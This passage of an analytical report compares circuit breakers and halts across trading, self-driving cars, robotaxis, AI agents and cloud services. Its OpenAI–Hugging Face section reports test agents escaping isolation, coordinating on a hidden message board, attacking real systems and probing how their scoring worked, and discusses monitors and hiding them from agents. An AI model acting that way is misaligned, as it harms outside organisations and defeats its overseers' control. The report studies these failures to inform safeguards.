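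Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, routers, incident response and the automatic link between firm-wide limits and order entry.

The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, though a second technician can also overlook a server. A limit connected to the router is a more general remedy, because it would have worked whatever the cause of the excess orders. Its drawbacks are harder to judge, because the case doesn't show how often such a limit would also have halted legitimate trading.

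Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not review its controls against mistaken orders more broadly.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Knight had no automatic stop between its program and the market. Uber's engineers had deliberately made their program pause before braking, and in the Tempe crash that pause took up most of the time between when the system recognized an emergency and the impact.

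On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained second-by-second data from Uber. The timeline below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

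| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted no conflict |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, still with no conflict |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
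| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

The system detected the emergency late partly because it discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object. Without those positions, it could not determine that the woman was moving across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

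The one-second pause applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. The system delayed braking so that it could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or so that the operator could take over. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car braked. Otherwise it slowed gradually and sounded an alert. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

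Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. The concern was reasonable, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, though that count does not show whether needless braking caused any of them.

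The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the pause affected the speed at impact. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking then, within its existing limits, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit on abrupt braking that Uber introduced after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These calculations ignore any lag in the brakes. On these figures, removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. The limit on abrupt braking and the late recognition of the hazard mattered at least as much.

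The operator was supposed to act during the one-second pause, but the system did not alert her when it began. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

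Volvo had also built collision warning and automatic braking into the car, but both were inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for prioritising their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, but a track test by Britain's Thatcham Research supported the result. The same model of car either missed a moving dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

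Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it kept Volvo's systems on, changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. It also removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision, retained an object's earlier positions, and put a second person back in the car. The crash car already had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber added a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman.

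Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the crash happened on a route where cars drove at up to 45 mph. At higher speeds a car has to react to objects farther away, where errors may be more common, so the result does not show whether false alarms would increase on the old routes. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but judging the pause from that figure would require knowing how often the pause was triggered and how often it prevented a needless stop.

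### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

Uber relied on a person in the car to handle what its system could not. Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver and send queries about uncertain situations to a remote team that serves the whole fleet.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and contributed to congestion.

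Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. It reported that the first lights failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

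The pharmacy queue calculation earlier assumes that orders arrive independently. Robotaxis' requests for help do not arrive independently during a power cut, because it makes many cars uncertain at once. The resulting backlog was a common-cause failure, because the cars shared a type of uncertainty and a remote team. It did not require any link between the cars. Stopping is often a safe fallback for one uncertain car, but many stopped cars can block a street. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

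Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Together, these stops lasted at least 53 hours. Waymo said that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

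City agencies described the effects on emergency services in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third car to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports about the cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so ending new rides does not by itself clear the streets.

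The city could not tell how widespread the problem was. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the CPUC in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Waymo kept the stoppage figures confidential until the end of that month. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had per car. Without the staffing figure, outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge in requests for help the remote operators could handle.

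Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for help less often. This reduces the remote team's load without adding staff, but it also removes some of the checks Waymo had introduced out of caution. The total of 7,000 successful crossings does not separate those with confirmation from those without, so it does not show how safely the cars manage without those checks. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a connection might not learn that it was in a marked area.

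Philip Koopman, a self-driving car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for regulation of remote operations. San Francisco wants emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. The city also reported an earlier warning from June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response.

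New state rules address part of this. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can order robotaxis out of an emergency zone, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes and that the state may limit fleet size. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The DMV had drafted the emergency-zone rule before the power cut, so the provisions were not simply a response to it.

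A hotline that answers within 30 seconds would have spared the dispatchers long waits, but it would have freed the ambulance sooner only if Waymo also had someone able to move the car.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, 2026

OpenAI's agents created links that the company had tried to prevent, whereas engineers had built the links that caused trouble at Knight, Uber and Waymo. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got around this isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one involved was a highly capable model for internal research.

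OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

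Broadly, the isolation failed because the agents could reach shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues count a place where agents can leave files for one another as a link. The test therefore had tight coupling where its designers expected none, and one agent's discovery could quickly reach hundreds of others. Running more agents side by side increased the risk, because any one of them might find a weakness that all could use.

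OpenAI had poor visibility into what its own agents were doing. It learned that they were responsible for the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face about revoking credentials, according to the software developer Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

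Knight, Uber, Waymo and OpenAI all had earlier warnings, but such warnings are easy to recognise after an accident. To judge how useful they were at the time, one would also have to count the similar signals that led to nothing and the staff hours needed to follow up each one.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI is strengthening network and access protections across its research systems and using several layers of defence to confine the places where models run code. It will test its security automatically and regularly, and it is expanding its monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning. It also plans changes to how it trains and audits models, and a central process for responding to incidents.

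These measures address both coupling and opacity, which fits OpenAI's diagnosis of the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company regarded it as much as a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions) as of security. A stronger barrier does not change what the agents try to do, and better training reduces the number of attempts but cannot rule them out.

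OpenAI also states that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a suitable monitor and did not use it effectively where its agents were most dangerous. But OpenAI already knew about this attack when it made the claim. A fairer test would use attacks that the monitor's designers had not seen, and would count how often the monitor flags legitimate security research, which can look much like an attack.

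The outside review leaves the matter unsettled because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. The reviewers therefore did not examine the weeks when staff might have intervened most easily.

Anthropic, another AI developer, had a similar problem because it configured its security evaluations wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three of Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during these evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. This kind of error is easier to correct than the problem at OpenAI, because staff can check the settings before a test starts and confirm that the models cannot reach real systems. OpenAI would need more than that check, because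 its models found ways around controls that were in place. The two disclosures are not enough to judge which company isolates its models better, since that would require knowing how many comparable tests each had run without a breach.

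## Trading halts: evidence from financial markets

Financial markets have the longest record of using circuit breakers on fast programs that respond to one another. The United States introduced a market-wide breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell more than 20% in one day in October 1987. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) cites a 2016 count of more than 30 countries with trading halts, price limits or similar rules.

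Trading programs are tightly coupled even if they exchange no messages, because each order can move a price that all the other programs read. Exchanges publish the thresholds for halts in advance and record the time of every order, so researchers can compare trading before and after a halt in far more detail than most accident reports allow. They still cannot observe how the same day would have gone without the halt.

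### How the halts work

Falls in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, trigger market-wide trading halts. A 7% fall from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares and related contracts for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts apply only until 3:25 p.m. Trading resumes when the time is up, whether or not anyone has found out why prices fell.

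A price band applies to a single share. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that the band follows the share's average price over the preceding five minutes, and that its width depends on the type of security, its last closing price and the time of day. A share that reaches the edge of the band enters a "limit state", in which it can trade only within the band. If trading cannot continue within the band, it pauses for five minutes, and an auction then sets a new price.

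The third mechanism is a pause of a few seconds on one exchange. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, uses one to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) describes the pause as a "reserve" state, in which traders can enter, change or cancel orders but the exchange executes none.

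| Mechanism | Trigger | Duration | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% from the last close | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | At a fixed time |
| Price band | Share cannot trade within a band around its recent average | 5 minutes | By auction |
| Short exchange pause | Stop-loss orders would drive the price out of a set range | 5 seconds in the 2010 case | Automatic, with the orders entered during the pause |

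Exchanges also combine price limits with trading pauses. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, the price of its share-index futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date) cannot move more than 7% overnight, but traders can still trade at the limit. A move of 3.5% within an hour pauses trading for two minutes.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

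On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a program was selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500. According to *The Flash Crash*, a study in the *Journal of Finance*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while the price fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

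Duffy (2010), who led the exchange's parent company, told the US Senate that just before the halt, the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, widened briefly to 6.5 points. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. According to CME Group, trading reopened at about 1,056.50 and the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

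The timing suggests that the pause helped, since it let buyers place orders while nobody could sell. But a rule that pauses trading after a very steep fall will often do so near the bottom, when unusually low prices may attract buyers even without a pause. One event is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the exchange had an interest in crediting its own safeguard.

An advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Its members saw the crash as proof of how closely the futures and share markets were connected, yet the pause had stopped only futures trading.

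### The single-share halts of 24 August 2015

Five years later, many separate, simultaneous halts also caused problems. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the market opened that Monday, the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 was more than 5% below its previous close. The E-mini had fallen to its 5% limit.

Such exchange-traded funds hold many shares but also trade as shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the securities the funds held, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Dealers therefore lacked current prices for many holdings, and some funds fell sharply.

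The price bands triggered 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. The missing prices only partly explain the halts, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile even though every Nasdaq share opened on schedule.

The reopening rules made matters worse. The exchange NYSE Arca allowed halted funds to reopen only within narrow price bands, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*, so a fund whose price had fallen far below the value of its holdings could not recover in one step. SEC staff thought the bands might have caused further delays.

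A halt in one place can thus remove information that other parts of the system need. If the hospital in the earlier example paused its summarising agent but left the dosing agent running, the dosing agent might work from yesterday's summaries. The same rule may also suit some parts of a system much better than others. SEC economists found that pauses and related events were much more common in "Tier 2" securities, broadly those outside the main indexes.

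### Market-wide halts in China and the United States

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index crossed both thresholds, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it crossed both again, and the session ended within 30 minutes of opening. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

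Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5%, halted trading for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached the second threshold of 550 points, which closed the market early. The United States then replaced its point thresholds with considerably wider percentage thresholds.

The American breaker did not halt trading again until March 2020, when the start of the pandemic triggered it four times in ten days. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. The wider gap between thresholds, six percentage points against two in China, may have helped by giving traders less reason to hurry after a reopening. But the comparison is weak evidence for that, because the news was different, Chinese share prices normally fluctuate more, and American traders had known about the rule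 for decades.

Wang, Kim and colleagues judge the Chinese breaker a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver says coordination between American exchanges worked very well during regular hours in March 2020, though it wants changes to the overnight futures halts. But Hui Chen, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

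### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later. If enough of them do, the price falls faster and the halt becomes more likely, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

Chen and his co-authors explain it with a model of one trading day. Two groups of investors trade a share that makes a single payment at the end of the day, and they disagree about how large the payment will be. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls from its opening level S₀ to (1 − α)S₀, so α = 0.05 means that a 5% fall closes the market.

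Let A be the price if all investors were optimists and B the lower price if all were pessimists. If the optimists own a fraction w of total wealth, the price without a breaker is

S = 1 / (w/A + (1 − w)/B)

which always lies between A and B. At the moment of closure, however, the price is simply B. Optimists normally borrow to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. They cannot keep those positions through a closure, because if the share lost value they could not sell it to repay the loan. The pessimists must therefore be willing to put all their own money into the share, and they will do so only at the price they think it is worth.

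Suppose optimists value an asset at 100, pessimists value it at 98.5, and optimists own 90% of the wealth. Without a circuit breaker the price is about 99.85, but when a breaker closes the market it is 98.5, so a small group of pessimists can determine the closing price. If pessimists owned more of the wealth, the closure would make less difference, because the price without a breaker would already be nearer to 98.5.

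The optimists anticipate this and start selling before the price reaches the threshold. In Chen and colleagues' main example, the threshold is 5% and the payment's expected size fluctuates by about 3% a day. A quarter of the way through the day, daily volatility reaches 6% at the threshold, roughly twice its level without a breaker. Three-quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5%, because investors face a shorter closure. The breaker makes very large daily price swings less likely but moderate ones more likely.

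Data from a period without a circuit breaker will underestimate how often the price will reach the threshold, because the breaker itself changes how people trade. A designer who relies on such data may set the threshold too tight.

By design, the model excludes panic, poor information and faulty software, which are among the main reasons for having a breaker. It also closes the market for the rest of the day, so it probably exaggerates the effect of a 15-minute halt and is a poor guide to a five-second one. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a breaker can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, doing more harm when trading is mainly risk-sharing and more good when it is mainly irrational speculation.

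The study tested the predictions on individual E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest circuit-breaker threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose increasingly fast, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the magnet effect, but large falls make markets volatile anyway, so comparing similar falls with and without a breaker would give stronger evidence.

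Daily price limits work somewhat differently from trading halts, and *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus in the research on them. Studies had observed a magnet effect in Korean shares, for example, whereas prices of American treasury bond futures tended to move away from the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes research from Tehran in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did, so professional traders do not necessarily calm a market.

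Better triggers might weaken the effect. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, a halt triggered by volatility attracts the price less than one triggered by the price level. Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as price.

### Evidence that halts help

The best argument for halting trading in a share may be the effect on other shares. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a suspension may not improve trading in the suspended share, but that in falling markets it helps stop poor trading conditions from spreading to others. Decoupling is meant to prevent this kind of spread. A study of only the halted shares could therefore miss the main benefit.

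Trading conditions in a share often improve after a halt. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* examined an American programme of single-share circuit breakers and found that volume, volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices surged around the triggering events. All three then gradually returned to normal, though they might have done so without the halts.

Simulations can repeat the same price fall under different rules. In the artificial market of *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), price limits and circuit breakers were about equally effective at preventing a fall if they used the same price range and time window. The paper compares them only for mistaken orders in a single share, and notes that a breaker on a whole index can set off a rush to sell. A local cut-off for a faulty AI agent resembles the single-share case, in which the simulated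 breakers worked.

### The cost of slowing orders

Exchanges can also slow trading without stopping it. The American exchange IEX, for example, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update prices before faster traders can exploit outdated ones. Such delays may improve liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, if dealers feel safe enough to offer better terms, but may reduce it if dealers withdraw their offers before a delayed order arrives.

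Chen and colleagues expect restrictions on trading frequency to have some of the same drawbacks as halts, including lower prices and higher volatility, because investors become less willing to hold risky positions. This prediction extends their theory and is not based on measurements of an order delay.

Researchers have measured a different drawback of short pauses after economic news. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied E-mini futures that hit a circuit breaker just after the release of economic figures. An earlier summary by Winkelmann (2025) reports that the pauses delayed the price adjustment and that prices then systematically overshot the level the news justified. Traders seemed to treat the pause itself as further news. A halt in an AI system could have a similar effect if other agents or their operators took it as a sign of a wider failure and withdrew too.

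### Proposals for AI agents

The most detailed proposal comes from Google DeepMind researchers. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, imagine large numbers of AI agents trading services in a "sandbox", an environment with controlled connections to the outside world. They want automatic monitoring to trigger a breaker when it detects, for example:

- a rapid increase in transactions between agents
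- one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources
- agents producing new software tools at an abnormal rate.

The response is tiered. The lowest tier raises the cost of transactions or limits requests for particular agents or parts of the market. The highest pauses all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes only after the anomaly has been analysed, classified and, if necessary, contained. The researchers also suggest tiny taxes on interactions between agents to discourage floods of requests, though they acknowledge that these taxes have their own risks.

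The restart rule differs from those on stock exchanges. A stock market reopens after a fixed time even if nobody understands what caused the halt. This prevents an indefinite closure, but it allowed China's market to fall again within minutes. Requiring an analysis before restarting would avoid that, but agents and their owners could not know how long they would have to wait. If they have urgent tasks, they may rush to finish them when a pause seems likely, as the optimists do in Chen's model.

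Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping details of the monitoring secret from the agents so that they cannot exploit it. This might also weaken the magnet effect, since agents cannot rush towards a threshold they do not know. The details may be hard to hide from agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, which were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest operators to plan for a halt.

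These ideas concern a future network, and nobody has tested them at that scale. Central banks are still studying how AI agents might affect markets. In her speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She is concerned that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify market stress. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features make agents herd.

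Breeden says this work could examine whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models, but she does not announce one. She also asks whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. That would address the cause of herding, while a breaker would only limit its effects. Markets already have halts triggered by price moves, whoever or whatever is trading, so a separate AI breaker would have to detect something those halts miss to add anything.

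### How far the analogy holds

A market has a price that all participants can see, and a sharp fall is a sign that something may be wrong. Most agent networks have no such shared measure. A sudden rise in transactions may mean a fault or just a busy morning, and some serious faults, like the hospital's missing kidney result, would not change any total. Even in markets, the shared measure can fail, as in August 2015, when funds traded without current prices for their holdings.

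An exchange also executes trades in one place, where it can stop them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for AI agents: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or no central authority governs the agents, as on the public internet. A circuit breaker is easiest to transfer to the first setting, and the agreed rules in the second could include one. On the open internet nobody can pause every agent, which is why Tomašev and colleagues put their market in a sandbox.

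Participants are also easier to identify in a market. Duffy reported that more than 250 firms and 9,000 user accounts had been active in the E-mini around the time of the flash crash, and the exchange could examine the most active ones. OpenAI, by contrast, did not initially know that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to have a registered identity linked to a legal owner. They also want any halt to extend to sub-tasks that an agent has passed to others, since these might otherwise continue.

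Pausing an AI agent also has different consequences from halting an exchange. During a trading halt, shares stay with their owners and unfilled orders can wait. An agent may stop halfway through a task while events around it continue, as happened when Waymo's cars stalled.

Finally, people may have reasons to avoid triggering a halt. In the hospital, too many rejected doses halt automatic dispensing, and the pharmacists must then do the work by hand. A pharmacist who knows that one more rejection will cause this may hesitate to reject a doubtful dose. The breaker would then act too rarely, the reverse of the magnet effect, and this would be harder to notice because the rejection rate would look acceptable.

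## Cut-offs and staged releases in large computing services

AI systems depend on ordinary computing services such as databases, login systems and networks. In the hospital, the agent that summarises notes cannot work if the patient database is down. Engineers protect these services with circuit breakers that test whether a fault has gone before fully restoring service, whereas a stock exchange reopens at a fixed time. They also release changes in stages to limit the damage from faulty ones.

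### The circuit-breaker algorithm

A software circuit breaker is a small program placed between an application and a service that it calls. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide, gives it three states, named after an electrical circuit, in which current flows when the circuit is closed:

- In the closed state, requests pass through and the breaker counts recent failures. The count resets at regular intervals, so that occasional errors do not add up. If failures exceed a threshold within a set period, the breaker opens and starts a timer.
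- In the open state, the breaker rejects every request immediately. The application can report an error, use a stored answer or try another service. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open.
- In the half-open state, the breaker lets a limited number of trial requests through. It closes after a set number of successes in a row, but a single failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

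Suppose the dosing agent looks up kidney results in a laboratory database. Its breaker might open after five lookups fail within 30 seconds, wait one minute and then allow three trial lookups. While the breaker is open, the agent would send its cases to a pharmacist.

Rejecting requests quickly also protects the application. Requests that wait for a failed service tie up memory and connections, and enough of them can make unrelated parts of the program fail. Engineers therefore often give each service its own pool of connections. If laboratory lookups have 20 connections, requests to a failed laboratory database can use up those 20 but not the ones used to check allergies. However, connections in one pool may sit idle while requests queue for another.

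A breaker that waits too long keeps refusing requests after the service has recovered, while one that waits too briefly switches back and forth and slows the application down. The default wait in one Microsoft programming library is five seconds, and the design guide suggests lengthening it to minutes if the fault persists. The guide also warns against using one breaker for several independent parts of a database, because a fault in one part can then block access to healthy ones.

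Small samples cause needless halts. At 12 reviews an hour, one rejection exceeds the hospital's 5% limit and halts dispensing. If each proposal independently has a 2% chance of deserving rejection on an ordinary day, the rule would halt dispensing in about 22% of hours. Applying the limit to batches of 100 proposals would cut the chance of a needless halt to under 2% per batch, but one pharmacist would need more than eight hours to review each batch.

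### How retries overload a service

Retrying a failed request is sensible when the fault lasts only a moment, but when a service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load. Suppose four programs form a chain that ends at a database, and each program makes up to three attempts at every call to the next. If the database keeps failing, each program can send three requests for every one it receives, so one request from a user can become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 requests to the database. If only one of the four programs retried, the database would receive three.

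A circuit breaker interrupts this multiplication, provided the programs stop retrying when it opens. Services can also limit how many requests they accept, or shed load by dropping less urgent work. During its October 2025 outage, Amazon Web Services (AWS) slowed background jobs in one service to keep capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. An overloaded hospital system might likewise stop writing discharge letters so that it could still process doses, although some patients would then go home later.

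### Overloads that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is an overload that persists after its trigger has gone, because the overloaded system keeps creating extra work or losing capacity. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, deals with 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, all 3,000 requests reach the database. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues even after the cache is restarted.

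Their model gives a load below which this cannot happen. Let C be the system's normal capacity, w₁ the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and w₂ the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. The system will recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load L satisfies

L < C / (w₁ × w₂)

With at most two retries per request, w₁ is 3. If the feedback does not reduce capacity, w₂ is 1, and a service that can handle 300 requests a second is safe below 100. With the chain of four retrying programs, w₁ is 81 and the limit falls below four requests a second. Few operators would leave that much capacity idle, and limiting retries is much cheaper.

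A system above the limit will not necessarily fail, because engineers may remove the trigger before the feedback builds up. Operators knowingly accept the risk because running below the limit is inefficient. In one of the cases Huang and colleagues studied, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of capacity had a large surge and recovered by itself when the surge ended.

The researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures, looking for a temporary trigger, a feedback loop that sustained the overload, and typical remedies such as load shedding. They found 21 and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 cases at 11 organisations. Metastable failures accounted for at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade.

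Engineers' errors, including faulty changes and undetected bugs, triggered about 45% of the public cases, and load spikes contributed to about 35%. Retries sustained more than half of the cases. Outages with a reported duration most often lasted four to ten hours, and the longest lasted just over three days. Engineers shed load directly in more than 55% of cases. Without understanding the feedback, they often could not tell how much load to shed, which prolonged some outages.

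These percentages come from a small sample of outages serious enough for a public report. The researchers used their judgement where reports lacked detail and marked some cases as only plausible. Their evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because they reproduced such failures in three test applications and had detailed data from Twitter. During a test at peak load there, longer queues made the software spend more time clearing its memory, which slowed it down and lengthened the queues further. The success rate stopped falling only after staff had shed enough load, and it stayed below target until they restarted the service.

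Operators cannot easily find such weaknesses in advance. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider testing alone infeasible because there are too many combinations of settings and conditions. They propose first using queue models and simulations to narrow down what to test.

### Four outages compared

CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and AWS have published detailed accounts of recent outages. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, Cloudflare carries traffic for websites and protects them from attack, and AWS rents out computing services.

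| Outage | Immediate cause | Time to correct it | What continued afterwards |
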